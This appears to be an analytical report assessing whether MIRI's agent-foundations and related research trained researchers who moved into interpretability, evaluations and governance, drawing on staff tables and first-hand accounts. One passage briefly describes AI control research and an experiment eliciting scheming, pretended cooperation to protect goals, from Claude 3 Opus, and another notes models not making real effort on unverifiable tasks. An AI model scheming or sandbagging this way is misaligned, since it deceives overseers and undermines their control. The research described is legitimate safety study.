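| Evan Hubinger | 2019–2023 | Alignment theory | Intern, OpenAI (safety) | Anthropic, safety research | Anthropic, 2023 |
| Peter Barnett | 2022– | Technical alignment | MATS; Center for Human-Compatible AI (safety) | MIRI, governance | MIRI, governance |

The evidence is good for the early years. MIRI recorded the months in which LaVictoire, Taylor, Critch, Garrabrant and Carey joined, and in March 2017 it counted seven research fellows and assistant fellows. The table lists six people for that month, and adding Yudkowsky gives seven.

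Later announcements are less complete. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) names Herreshoff, Eisenstat, Benson-Tilsen and Demski as four new full-time researchers, and reports that LaVictoire and Taylor had left. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists research staff hired in 2017 but omits Herreshoff. The list begins with "including", so it doesn't claim to be complete, but anyone relying on it would miss Herreshoff, whose later career is hard to trace. An older MIRI team page also labels its research section "non-exhaustive" and omits Barnett, who had already joined.

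The table is probably missing several people whom MIRI hired after 2018. In its review of 2018, published in May 2019, MIRI thought it would most likely make six to eight research hires between its 2017 fundraiser post and the end of 2019, but the table has only five. MIRI also forecast that it would have 20 researchers by February 2020. Even if everyone whose leaving date is unconfirmed was still there, the table and Yudkowsky would account for only 16, so at least four people are missing if MIRI reached 20.

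Some of the missing people may be among those Rice lists under MIRI without a role, such as Vivek Hebbar, Jeremy Gillen and Jason Gross. Another possible omission is Thomas Kwa, who reportedly moved from MIRI to METR, the evaluations organisation, but whom Rice doesn't list under MIRI. If he held a staff post at MIRI, he would be the only person in the table who went into evaluations, so it is worth asking him and applying the same inclusion rule to him as to everyone else.

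### The counts

| Destination | People | Share of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0 | 0% |
| Evaluations | 0 | 0% |
| Governance | 1 | 5% |
| Other safety work | 5 | 26% |
| Still in agent foundations, or still at MIRI in the same field | 5 | 26% |
| Left the field | 0 confirmed | 0% |
| Unknown | 8 | 42% |

Six of the 19 moved from MIRI's research into another kind of safety work. Barnett moved to governance within MIRI, while Hubinger, Shlegeris, Weinstein-Raun, Critch and Carey went to other organisations.

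If all eight unknowns left AI safety, movers make up 32% of the staff. If all eight found other safety work, the share is 74%. Dropping the unknowns gives 55%, but this assumes that they moved to other safety work at about the same rate as the people who could be traced. That's unlikely, because safety organisations publish staff pages, which Rice's project collects, whereas a software company that hired a former MIRI engineer would have no reason to announce it. The true share is therefore probably nearer 32% than 74%, and the four or more missing hires could lower it further.

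Some former agent-foundations researchers very likely left the field. MIRI (2017) reported that higher researcher turnover had left it with fewer net additions than it had budgeted for. It later explained that the people on its machine-learning agenda had moved on amicably to "other projects", which it did not name.

The evidence for these moves also varies in strength. Hubinger and Barnett have described their own. For Shlegeris, Weinstein-Raun, Critch and Carey, the evidence is mostly Rice's database, which lists organisations without dates. The order is clear for Shlegeris and Weinstein-Raun, because MIRI published their earlier employers when it hired them, and neither Redwood Research nor Ought was among them. Critch must have started at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, after he joined MIRI, because the center didn't exist when MIRI hired him. The evidence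 is weakest for Carey, whom Rice lists at OpenAI, Ought, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a Cambridge centre on existential risk, because he may have worked at one or more of them before MIRI.

MIRI's *Team* page still lists Soares, Fallenstein, Eisenstat and Barnett, the only four people whose 2026 posts are confirmed by a current first-hand page. The best-documented part of the table therefore covers people who are still at MIRI.

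### Agent foundations produced no confirmed movers

The training claim looks quite different for each kind of research MIRI has done. Soon after Open Philanthropy's advisers finished their reviews, MIRI (2016) described who was working on what. Fallenstein, Garrabrant, Demski and Benson-Tilsen worked on logical uncertainty, decision theory and related problems, though Demski and Benson-Tilsen had not yet joined the full-time staff. Taylor, LaVictoire, Critch and Carey worked mainly on the machine-learning agenda, which asked how to make systems built with ordinary machine learning tolerate errors and learn the right goals. From late 2017 MIRI also hired software engineers for its new project. It published little about who did what after that, so the table assigns people to engineering based on their backgrounds.

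| Main work at MIRI | Stayed | Moved to other safety work | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Machine-learning agenda | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Engineering | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Other or not stated | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

None of the six confirmed movers worked mainly on agent foundations. Critch came closest, because he gave talks on logical induction at Princeton, Harvard and MIT and worked out a way for people who disagree about facts to settle on a joint policy. At MIRI, the others worked on machine learning, software or their own approach to alignment.

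Defenders of agent foundations sometimes cite people who moved from MIRI to Anthropic or Redwood Research, but these people worked in a different MIRI programme. This matters to a funder because the next grant might pay for only one of those programmes. A grant for logicians would support more people like Garrabrant, whose record is evidence that such researchers stay in agent foundations, not that they go on to join interpretability teams.

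The numbers are small, and one email from Benson-Tilsen could change the agent-foundations row from none in six to one in six. The comparison is also slightly unfair because of timing. Garrabrant was at MIRI for eight and a half years and Demski for seven, and they left only because MIRI closed the team in June 2024. People rarely leave a job they want, so there are only about two years of fair evidence on where agent-foundations researchers go when they need a new job.

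Early evidence suggests that former agent-foundations researchers try to carry on with their work. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Abram Demski wrote that he had been out of work for a little over a month. He had spent much of the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the closure of MIRI's agent-foundations team, and then on applying for grants and jobs. He had not secured any money but had decided to mostly stop worrying about it and return to the questions he thought most important. Supporters set up a network called AFFINE to raise money for several former team members, but it raised relatively little.

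MIRI still lists Eisenstat and Fallenstein as staff, describing their work only as "Research". Both worked on agent foundations for years, and the table is based on the assumption that they still work on it or on something close. If MIRI has given them other work, they too would count as movers who stayed at MIRI.

The case for training as a byproduct depends on people leaving and doing well at something else. A defender could reasonably answer that a programme should want people to stay, and that MIRI hired Garrabrant for the work he would do there, but that is a reason to value the research.

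### Movers who already worked on AI safety

Two of the six researchers who moved, Hubinger and Barnett, had worked on AI safety before MIRI hired them, so their cases can't support the recruitment claim. Their moves also have the best evidence of the six.

Hubinger came to MIRI from an internship at OpenAI, where he had worked with Christiano. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, he wrote that he had chosen MIRI as the "easiest, most convenient place for me to continue doing research". He left for Anthropic three years later because AI was advancing quickly and he wanted to be closer to the systems themselves. He planned to divide his time between theory and experiments, didn't think his views on safety had changed in any important way, and kept an affiliation with MIRI. On this evidence, MIRI gave him three years of freedom. That may have been worth a great deal, but he was already a safety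 researcher and would very probably have remained one without MIRI.

Barnett had a master's degree in physics and had published on quantum optics and quantum fluids. According to MIRI, he then joined the first cohort of MATS and worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI on reward learning, inferring from people's behaviour or feedback what an AI system should aim at. He joined MIRI in December 2022 and worked on technical alignment before moving to its governance team, which was formed in February 2024. If any organisation turned him from a physicist into a safety researcher, it was probably MATS.

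Three more of the 19 had done AI research, though not on safety. Taylor had worked with machine learning, Eisenstat had worked at Google on constructing deep-learning models automatically, and Demski was finishing a doctorate on designs for general-purpose AI. They could already talk to a machine-learning team when they arrived at MIRI, so if one of them later joined such a team, MIRI could claim less credit for that person's technical skills but still some for the interest in safety.

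That leaves Shlegeris, Weinstein-Raun, Critch and Carey, 21% of the staff, as movers whom MIRI may have brought into the field. This is an upper limit, because nobody has established what Critch and Carey were doing about AI safety before they joined. It also counts only movers, so it leaves out Garrabrant, whose doctorate was on counting problems in mathematics and who may well work on AI safety because of MIRI. If so, his case supports the recruitment claim but not the claim that the training carries over to other work.

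Weinstein-Raun's career is the clearest example in favour of the byproduct defence. He worked on software for a genomics laboratory, then spent two years on self-driving cars at Cruise. After attending a workshop that MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality, he joined MIRI's staff, and he later worked at the AI safety organisations Ought and Redwood Research. Each step fits the defence, but the workshop that brought him in was meant to find engineers, and a funder could pay for workshops like that without paying for any speculative research.

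Rice lists 25 people under Redwood Research, and at least five of them also appear under MIRI: Shlegeris, Weinstein-Raun, Christiano, MIRI's chief executive Malo Bourgon and its board member Blake Borgeson. People who already knew each other through MIRI evidently played a large part in Redwood. If Redwood would not have existed without those connections, MIRI's contribution is bigger than two names in a table. The connections also weaken the evidence about skills, because an employer who has known a candidate for years may hire him for reasons that have little to do with what he learned in his last job.

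### People who went from training programmes into MIRI

Researchers move in both directions between speculative research and the direct training programmes. MIRI's 2026 team page lists four technical governance researchers, three of whom (Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis) had been through MATS.

Scher earned a psychology degree in 2022, spent a year learning the technical background and helping to build the field, and started alignment research with MATS in summer 2023. He later managed four research teams in SPAR, another mentoring programme, on subjects including interpretability, and joined MIRI in July 2024. Abecassis designed video games and was lead designer of the strategy game Teamfight Tactics. At MATS he studied US-China competition under Lisa Thiergart, who was then at MIRI.

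Thiergart had herself trained at MATS, where in 2023 she helped develop activation steering, a technique that changes a language model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal activations while it runs. She joined MIRI that summer as research manager and founded its governance team the following February. MATS's page *Lisa Thiergart* lists her later posts as senior director at IST, a security think tank, and founder of SL5, a project on protecting AI data centres against attacks by governments.

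Scher, Abecassis and Thiergart aren't in the main table because MIRI hired them after the cut-off, two for governance and one to manage research. Adding them would raise the number of people who went from MIRI into governance from one to four, which would be misleading because nobody on the governance team learned governance through agent foundations. Barnett is the only member who had done alignment research on MIRI's staff, and he too had come from MATS, so the team mostly reflects training at MATS.

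MIRI's hiring also changed over time. None of the 17 researchers who joined by the end of 2018 has a confirmed earlier job in AI safety at another organisation, although several had attended MIRI's own workshops and courses, including Tarleton, who was at the first summer fellowship. Hubinger and Barnett, who joined later, had both worked on safety elsewhere. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, but the change is what one would expect as other routes into the field opened. MIRI's early record is therefore a poor guide to how many new people a speculative programme would bring into the field today.

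### METR and the interpretability groups that theorists founded

The table tracks individuals, so it would miss any organisation that grew out of a speculative programme. The best-known possible example is METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. It began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, whose other team worked on theory, and became a separate organisation in 2023.

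Rice's entry for the Alignment Research Center has 25 names, with theory and evaluations staff mixed together, again without roles or dates. Elizabeth Barnes, who led the evaluations team, also appears under the Center for Human-Compatible AI, so she had other connections in the field. The theory work would count as training here only if someone who had been trying to formalise explanations of neural networks had joined Barnes's team and become good at testing models. The list doesn't show that anyone did. METR's history does support a claim about incubation, because an organisation founded for theory took on an evaluations team and housed it until it could manage alone. A funder could give the Alignment Research Center considerable credit for that, but should not expect the same from a programme that employs only theorists and has no plan to house anyone else.

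Defenders of speculative research also point to Timaeus and Simplex, interpretability groups founded by theorists. These would be the most direct examples of theory turning into interpretability, and the main table has none. But their founders count as movers only if they first worked in a speculative alignment programme. Adam Shai of Simplex did, as a PIBBSS fellow, but his three months there are too short under the rule the table applies to MIRI. A funder who wants to count him should also count every other PIBBSS fellow and find out where they all went. Timaeus's founders can't be classified until someone establishes which of them, if any, a speculative programme had paid.

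## Which skills carry over to interpretability, evaluations and governance

An interpretability team that hires a former agent-foundations researcher may be hiring her for abilities she had before she joined the programme. Her training carried over only if it taught her something she uses in the new job. Nobody seems to have compared how quickly researchers from these programmes and newcomers from computer science become productive in interpretability, evaluations or governance, so the best evidence is what those who moved have said about their own careers.

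Three accounts are detailed enough to use. The closest to agent foundations is *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a LessWrong dialogue by Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon. Bird Concept and Raemon (both forum names) questioned Kwa and three other members of a small MIRI team, and Nate Soares, who had mentored the team, added a reply. The team had been studying how an idealised agent would reason about reaching its goals. Its members wrote in September 2023, as Kwa's year at MIRI was ending, so they could not yet know what the work would be good for.

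Buck Shlegeris, who went from MIRI to Redwood Research, gave his account with much more hindsight. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded around mid-2025, he and Greenblatt went through Redwood's history project by project. Alex Turner did a theoretical doctorate on alignment at a university, not at MIRI. Soon after finishing it, he listed his mistakes in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022).

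All of these people were still working on AI safety when they gave their accounts. Someone who left because nothing carried over would have had little reason to write about it on the same forums, so the accounts probably make transfer look easier than it is.

### Mathematical maturity

Mathematical maturity is the ability to read unfamiliar mathematics, state problems exactly and notice gaps in an argument. Agent foundations requires more of it than any of the fields its researchers move to, so defenders of agent foundations are likely to name this skill first.

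When Redwood took up interpretability in late 2021, Shlegeris joined the work partly because he thought he was better than most safety researchers at inventing mathematical concepts. In 2025 he still more or less believed this, but he had decided that the talent was "absolutely not the most relevant skill set" for interpretability. He thought Redwood should have run the simplest experiments that nobody had tried and reported what it saw, like biologists with the first microscope.

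In a Redwood project that took a mathematical approach, Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague, studied how very small language models predict whether the next word should be "is" or "was". He rewrote each model as a sum, in which the first terms captured how individual words affected the prediction and later terms corrected for how words acted together. He found a great many small rules, each adjusting the others, and could not write them down in a form that reproduced the model's behaviour without training another model. The higher terms also took so much computation that the team spent much of its time on infrastructure. Most of this research was never published.

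The mathematics had some value. Redwood developed causal scrubbing, a method that scores how well an explanation accounts for what a model does. When the team applied it to other researchers' published explanations, the scores were unimpressive, which helped to convince both men that the field understood less than its papers implied. Interpretability needs theorists who ask what would count as a correct explanation. Still, both now think Redwood should probably not have worked on interpretability at all, so its experience is a weak argument for sending mathematicians there.

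Greenblatt blamed many of the mistakes on a more general weakness, the team's poor instincts about how to direct research. The team did not know when to give up on an approach or how to get a rough first version working. People learn these skills by finishing projects, and a mathematician who has spent three years on one hard problem may have finished very few.

Turner's experience suggests that theorists can also learn more mathematics than they need. He studied analysis, geometry and topology partly because he felt behind until he knew as much as the thinkers he admired. He was proud of the mathematics he had learned, but he thought trying to catch up had been a mistake.

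The mathematics useful for evaluations is mostly statistics, such as working out how many times to run a test before trusting the score. Governance researchers rarely need much mathematics, although some have to follow a technical argument well enough to explain it to an official.

### Choosing problems where no method exists

A student in an established field can usually copy the method of an earlier paper, but researchers in agent foundations often start with a vague worry and must turn it into a question that someone could answer. They call this "deconfusion". If it is a general skill, it should be useful in any young field, including interpretability.

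In Soares's method, as Kwa described it, the researcher looks for two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and another that it is impossible. She then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the conflict goes away. The team practised on free will, using the example of someone who drives past a cliff and feels that he could have swerved off it, although in a deterministic universe he could not have. Kwa thought this was just a confusion about the word "could". By the end of the year he felt much more competent at working through such conflicts, but he still didn't know how to find ones worth working on.

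Jeremy Gillen, who joined the same team in May 2023, was much more positive and wrote that he had learned more in the previous six months than in any other part of his life. His main example started with an agent that could improve its beliefs about the world without losing track of what its goal meant. He modelled its beliefs as a network of linked probabilities, so that the agent could replace one part with a more detailed version without changing the goal. Peter Barnett pointed out that this agent seemed unable to plan to gather evidence. Fixing this required the agent to model its own future planning, which led the team to one of the problems that had motivated logical induction. Gillen valued the practice of making a tiny version of a problem and seeing how it failed, and didn't claim that any of this was new to the field.

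Kwa and Gillen were on the same team with the same mentor, so the difference between them probably comes from temperament and timing. Barnett's view fell between theirs. He was disappointed by the lack of progress, but thought some of the team had learned things that would be hard to learn elsewhere. He said the team suddenly improved in about June 2023, when it finally understood what Soares wanted. Gillen had arrived a month before the improvement, and Kwa had gone part-time two or three months before it.

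All sides more or less agreed that the teaching arrangements were poor. The team talked to Soares for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. According to Kwa, only Barnett had more than a year and a half of research experience. Kwa wrote that they often dropped a direction because it was intractable or irrelevant and learned very little from doing so. He thought that people practising a skill should choose problems they can solve at least half the time. Barnett believed the team had often lost months to work that Soares did not consider promising. Seven years earlier, Open Philanthropy had compared MIRI's output with that of an unsupervised graduate student, and the comparison would have fitted this team too.

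Soares replied that he had never set out to mentor anyone. Vivek Hebbar, another member of the team, had asked him to, and he had reluctantly agreed to give occasional attention. The team's experience is therefore weak evidence of what MIRI could teach when it tried, but fair evidence of what a junior researcher could expect there in 2022.

Interpretability may not need deconfusion as much as theorists suppose. Kwa thought deconfusion might be a bottleneck there, but suspected that the field needed more data first. He pointed to biology, where John von Neumann reasoned from first principles that organisms must pass on hereditary information in digital form, but researchers needed crystallography data to find the structure of DNA. A reader commenting on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* defended investing in early conceptual work and disputed many of his claims. Kwa later noted that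 a comment had changed his mind about another of his examples, Einstein's discovery of relativity from very little data.

Practice at theory can also teach people to choose research problems badly. Open-ended research left Turner free to pick any problem, and he stayed with familiar ones. When a colleague suggested in 2019 that he draw up a complete picture of the alignment problem, he avoided it because he felt unready, and he kept proving theorems because it felt good. He later thought he should have stopped working much sooner on his two main topics, which were measures of an AI system's side effects and proofs that capable agents tend to seek power.

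A researcher who can turn a vague fear into a test would be useful to an evaluations team. But such tests produce results within days or weeks, so a researcher used to going a year without a result has to learn to work at that pace.

### Detailed models of how AI could go wrong

The strongest testimony for transfer concerns a view of the problem rather than a technique. Barnett wrote that he had become much better at thinking about alignment and could now predict, roughly as Soares would, why a given proposal would fail. He didn't believe anyone could learn this from MIRI's published writing alone. Kwa, who was more critical, said that an essay by Soares that had once seemed vague now felt natural. The essay argues that an AI system's abilities may suddenly extend to new situations while its good behaviour does not. Kwa gave the argument less than an 80% chance of being basically true.

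Barnett is also the only member of MIRI's research staff up to 2022 who is confirmed to have moved into governance. In September 2023 he was wondering whether, even if MIRI was right about alignment, the technical side was too hard and "we should just do communications and politics instead". By 2024 he was on MIRI's governance team. The research seems to have changed his mind about which work was worth doing, and it gave him a detailed argument to take into policy. He would still have had to learn how agencies write rules and what officials can act on, and nothing the team did in 2022 and 2023 prepared him for that.

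Redwood's experience shows that speculative thinking about AI is useful and that little of it depends on MIRI. For several years Shlegeris gave talks on what a company should do if it had to build a very powerful AI system that same year. A conversation on the subject in 2023 led Redwood to AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm even if they deliberately work against their developers. The first control paper took about four months, with two or three people working on it on average. Greenblatt then looked for evidence that models might scheme, meaning pretend to cooperate in order to protect their goals. He gave Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus room to reason at length in a situation where its existing preferences gave it a motive to scheme, and he had most of the main results within about six weeks.

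Both projects are close to evaluations, and both started from a clear idea of what might go wrong. But Shlegeris and Greenblatt credited much of their early thinking to Paul Christiano, whose blog archives they read in detail and whom they talked to regularly. Shlegeris dated this to the middle of 2021, when he had already spent two years at MIRI. They also thought that only a couple of dozen people had the concepts to discuss these questions properly, although there was little to learn and some newcomers picked it all up immediately. If they are right, the concepts are valuable and scarce, but people can learn them without spending years on a speculative programme.

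Greenblatt also complained that people far more pessimistic than he was had shaped many of the field's ideas and dismissed approaches that might work. A researcher who moves from MIRI may therefore arrive with a detailed model that her new colleagues consider wrong. That could help in evaluations, since a tester who expects the worst will look harder for it, but it might make her miserable on a team trying to make a modest method work.

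### Contacts, reputation and private research

Several of Redwood's early staff and supporters knew one another through MIRI. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), an anonymous criticism of Redwood, lists Soares among the prominent people who endorsed the organisation when it launched. It also states that Redwood hired almost exclusively from the effective altruism movement, a community that tries to do as much good as possible and supplies much of AI safety's staff and money. In a field that hires this way, a few years at MIRI were clearly an advantage, though they would have counted for less with a university or a government department.

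Contacts also tell people when to stop a project. Shlegeris pointed out so many problems to Kwa's team near the end of its project that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists to lead to easy discoveries. MIRI's secrecy had made such conversations harder.

In 2018, MIRI adopted a policy of not publishing by default, reasoning that an insight into how minds work might help companies build more capable AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. While still at MIRI, Shlegeris described most of his technical work as "nondisclosed-by-default" in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. An employer who had never met him could have read his public answers and outreach material, but very little of the research that had taken up much of his time.

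By 2022 the rules allowed Kwa's team to share its own ideas at its discretion but required permission for anything that came from Soares. The project was meant to help the team absorb Soares's way of thinking, so nearly every idea was partly his. Kwa wrote that before sharing anything they would have needed a long conversation about which insight came from which, and that this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all. He thought the policy had been too cautious for a team that was stuck, but Gillen found the requirements basically reasonable.

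Secrecy also limited what Soares taught the team. He kept most of his concrete models from them because the models were close to ideas that could make AI more capable. By Kwa's account, Soares thought that good researchers could manage without the models and that the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk of sharing them. Bird Concept had heard a related complaint from earlier MIRI employees, whose managers had asked them to build components without explaining what they were for. An engineer can learn to write better software that way, but won't learn much about how to choose a research project.

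Turner's doctorate is an example of how a public record of work can help a theorist. He had been bad at writing academic papers, but by the end NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had selected two of his as "spotlights". A commenter reported often giving the power-seeking paper to researchers at DeepMind, because they took a formal conference paper more seriously than older essays on the same subject. Turner later became a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and his forum profile includes a series on interpreting a network that solves mazes. He held a postdoctoral post at Berkeley before joining DeepMind, so the papers only partly explain how he got there.

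Kwa had to start building a research record after he left. When he advertised for collaborators in the dialogue, he asked for a relevant doctorate or two papers at top machine-learning conferences, but the secrecy rules had made it hard for his own team to publish such papers. He published a research journal in November 2023 and, in May 2024, work on how reinforcement learning can go wrong when the reward is an imperfect measure of what the designer wants. He had posted on a closely related problem in May 2023, while still working part-time at MIRI, so he apparently carried over a theme from his theoretical work that he had been able to write about publicly.

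### Machine-learning practice

Researchers who moved to these fields most often lacked practical experience of machine learning. MIRI knew this and ran a retraining programme, managed by Shlegeris while he was there, that paid people to study machine learning for three months. The programme was separate from MIRI's own research, so the institute evidently did not expect that research to teach the same thing.

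Shlegeris had studied some machine learning before he joined MIRI, and had spent a month on trial at OpenAI with Christiano. By his own account he wasn't great at the work and didn't much like running experiments. So when Redwood began in 2021, its leader had some background in machine learning but little research experience in it.

The anonymous critics thought experience in machine-learning research mattered a great deal. They described Shlegeris as having three years of software engineering experience and a limited background in machine-learning research, and they discounted his two years at MIRI because its focus was "quite distinct from contemporary ML". They compared the four years that Redwood's most experienced machine-learning researcher had spent at OpenAI to a newly completed doctorate. They concluded that the shortage of senior researchers was partly to blame for at least two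 changes of direction that led to people losing their jobs.

The critics' main example was Redwood's first project. The team tried to build a filter so reliable that a language model continuing a story would never describe an injury, even when people tried to trick it. The filter improved but still failed. The critics called this wholly unsurprising, since hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade failing at similar defences, and thought a more thorough reading of the literature would have saved time and money.

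Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, disagreed with part of this. He argued that any ambitious project that fails looks doomed afterwards, and he thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but pursued it too slowly. He admitted that Redwood had lost time because it didn't know the literature, including a few weeks on a difficulty that other researchers already knew about. But he rated Shlegeris above most people with doctorates in machine learning, describing him as weaker at experiments but very strong conceptually, in ways that translate well. Some of the critics then revised their opinion of Shlegeris. Steinhardt was hardly neutral, but his assessment is specific and he had watched Shlegeris work. It is the best published evidence that conceptual strength carries over, although he didn't attribute that strength to MIRI.

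Shlegeris has since agreed with much of the criticism. He said in 2025 that the first project had gone surprisingly badly, and that Redwood had initially presented the results as better than they were and later apologised. He wished he had assumed that his first machine-learning paper would be poor and had started with a one-month project, so that the mistakes would have wasted less time.

Shlegeris took about two and a half years to produce work that both men think went really well. Redwood began its first project in mid-2021 and released the control paper in late 2023. Some of the delay had nothing to do with his training. Redwood grew to about 20 people, including interns, before it knew what it wanted to do, and the models available at the time were too weak for some of its ideas. Shlegeris also thought Redwood had been lucky to find a setting for the control project that was easy to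 study.

People can learn enough to start running experiments in three weeks or three months, but learning to judge which experiments are worth running seems to take years. In December 2021 Redwood ran a three-week machine-learning course for about 40 people who wanted to work on alignment. Shlegeris said that many of them, perhaps most, now work on AI safety, though he added that a lot of them would have done so anyway. He thought one participant, Elizabeth Barnes, later of METR, had found the course helpful.

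Kwa left MIRI without much machine-learning experience, by his own account, even though interpretability was one of the two fields that excited him most. While there, he had asked Soares for more concrete projects and spent a few months, on and off, on two of them, one of which was about how neural networks transfer style. He made little progress, and when he went back for advice he learned that Soares had never been very excited about either project. Soares explained that he had been trying to teach a method of following one's own curiosity, whereas Kwa had wanted practice at something he could finish.

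The table compares the skills with what each field needs. The entries are judgements based on these accounts and on people's daily work in each field.

| Skill | Interpretability | Evaluations | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical maturity | Useful, but more than enough of it | Useful, mostly as statistics | Rarely needed |
| Choosing problems without a method | Useful if experiments follow quickly | Useful for deciding what to measure | Useful for questions no law covers yet |
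| Models of how AI could go wrong | Useful for choosing what to look for | Needed | Needed |
| Contacts within AI safety | Useful for jobs and criticism | Useful for jobs and criticism | Little use with officials |
| Published work | Needed, often missing | Useful, often missing | Needed, often missing |
| Machine-learning practice | Needed, usually missing | Needed, usually missing | Enough to follow the evidence |

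Governance demands little machine learning, but it needs knowledge of law and institutions, which agent foundations does not provide. The table leaves out this knowledge because it covers only skills that a speculative programme might teach, so governance looks like the easiest move on this list.

### What changing fields costs researchers elsewhere

In *The pivot penalty in research* (Nature, 2025), Ryan Hill, Yian Yin, Carolyn Stein and colleagues analysed millions of papers and patents. They measured how far researchers had changed direction by comparing the journals each paper cited with those its author had cited in earlier work. The further researchers had moved, the less likely their new paper was to be among the most cited in its field. This penalty appeared almost everywhere, including among people who turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic, and it has grown over the past five decades.

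Applied to alignment, the finding suggests that a logician who joins an interpretability team will struggle more than someone who worked on MIRI's machine-learning agenda. The confirmed moves from MIRI fit this, since none of the people who moved had worked mainly on agent foundations, but there are too few cases to prove anything.

The study found the penalty at every career stage, so it would not disappear even if most movers are young and have little expertise to lose, though it might be smaller. A better objection is that the method suits people with a substantial publication record. Someone who came to MIRI from a software company and then published nothing for three years has hardly any earlier papers to compare with. Citations are also a poor measure of how useful a new member of an evaluations team is, because much of her work will be building tests that appear under other people's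 names. The study therefore gives a funder good reason to expect a penalty but no estimate of its size.

### What hiring teams wanted

In 2024, MATS published interviews with 31 people from across AI safety about the researchers their teams needed. Besides the Connectors whom Kidd wanted to train, it described Iterators, who run experiments quickly and build on the results, and Amplifiers, who are best at managing and communicating. Iterators were in the greatest demand overall, but teams of roughly 10 to 30 people wanted Amplifiers more. Kidd observed low demand for Connectors, and a good agent-foundations researcher who learns some machine learning is likely to become one.

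Redwood is a partial exception. By mid-2025 it had 12 full-time employees, some of whom mainly wrote about AI safety, and Shlegeris was considering hiring more people just to write. He held back because he wasn't sure how much good such writing did. He also wanted the writers to work alongside Redwood's other staff, and Greenblatt had come to think that small groups who run their own experiments get results fastest. An organisation like this could hire a former theorist and use her models of AI risk immediately, but few such organisations exist.

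AI systems now write much of the code that newcomers used to spend months learning to write, which should make the move easier. Shlegeris edited the podcast with software that he and Anthropic's Claude Code wrote from scratch, because he didn't want to learn an existing program. Claude struggled most with a video tool whose output it could not easily check. Greenblatt similarly thought that current models often fail to make a real effort on research tasks where nobody can verify the answer, such as coming up with good ideas.

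If they are right, a researcher moving into these fields no longer needs to be a strong engineer to get an experiment running, and knowing what to ask matters more than it did, which favours theorists. But somebody still has to notice when the result is wrong, and theorists have had the least practice at that. Greenblatt and Shlegeris described several experiments that would need more curiosity than engineering. In one, a researcher trains a model on a single example and looks at how its answers to other questions change. A funder could ask an agent-foundations researcher to spend a month on something like this and write it up. The result would be better evidence of whether their skills transfer than anything they could say in advance.

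## What the same people could have done instead

Someone who learned useful skills at MIRI might have learned more elsewhere. To judge what MIRI added, a funder has to compare each researcher's career with the best alternative that person had at the time. For most of the years when MIRI was hiring, those alternatives were much worse than they are today.

### The choices open before 2021

When MIRI hired its first full-time researchers in 2014, there were no AI safety fellowships. OpenAI was founded at the end of 2015, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI opened in 2016. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audits 17 training programmes, none older than AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, grew out of reading groups at Cambridge. Its founders recall looking for a way into the field in 2021 and finding no courses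 and few people to talk to. MATS ran its first programme that winter.

The backgrounds of the 19 research staff MIRI hired by the end of 2022 suggest what they would otherwise have done. Eight came from technology companies and would probably have stayed there. Three came from mathematics or logic, where the usual next step was a university post or a software job. Jessica Taylor, Sam Eisenstat and Abram Demski had done AI research, and Evan Hubinger and Peter Barnett had already worked on safety. The backgrounds of the other three are unconfirmed.

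Ordinary software work was decent preparation for the fields that MIRI's alumni later entered, because much of the work in interpretability and evaluations is engineering. An engineer who stayed at Google until 2021 would have had better habits for that work than one who had spent three years writing unpublished Haskell, but would have been much less likely to enter those fields at all. For the eight people from technology companies, MIRI's contribution therefore depends mostly on whether it brought them into those fields, and less on the skills they gained there.

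A machine-learning doctorate would have given a researcher a supervisor and a list of publications, both of which MIRI's junior staff tended to lack. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, a consultancy, estimate that supporting a graduate student in the United States costs roughly $60,000 a year. Universities and governments usually pay this, so a doctorate could have cost a safety donor nothing. But few professors worked on AI safety. Alex Turner managed to write a doctorate on alignment, but a student who had never heard the arguments for worrying about AI would have had little reason to choose the subject.

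Critics who call speculative programmes an inefficient way to train people usually mean that a short course would do the same for less money. Before 2018 there was no such course for donors to fund, and setting one up would have been hard. Reading groups are cheap to run, so somebody could have started an early version of BlueDot in 2014. Preparing people for jobs is harder because it takes methods to teach, people who have used them and employers who want them. In 2024 ARENA, a London course in machine-learning engineering for safety work, spent a week on interpretability. Nearly everything on the syllabus for that week, from the transformer design behind today's language models to the tools for examining it, dates from 2017 or later, and most of it from after 2020.

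The criticism gets stronger from 2018, because by then MIRI itself was offering direct training and a donor could pay for that alone.

### MIRI's retraining grant

In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 for MIRI's retraining project. The money was for stipends and guidance for programmers and other technical people considering a move into AI safety, so that they could leave their jobs and study full-time. MIRI expected each person to need three to six months.

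Three people are known to have received stipends, one more than MIRI counted in its review of that year. Buck Shlegeris, who ran the project, had met all three while recruiting for MIRI. He wanted people who were already fairly sure they would work on safety, rather than machine-learning enthusiasts who might find the subject interesting. Two finished, and both reproduced the results of several papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. One then got a job in AI safety, and the other became a data scientist who hoped to work on safety eventually. The third was still studying when Shlegeris gave this account, and nobody seems to have published what happened to that person or to anyone who came later.

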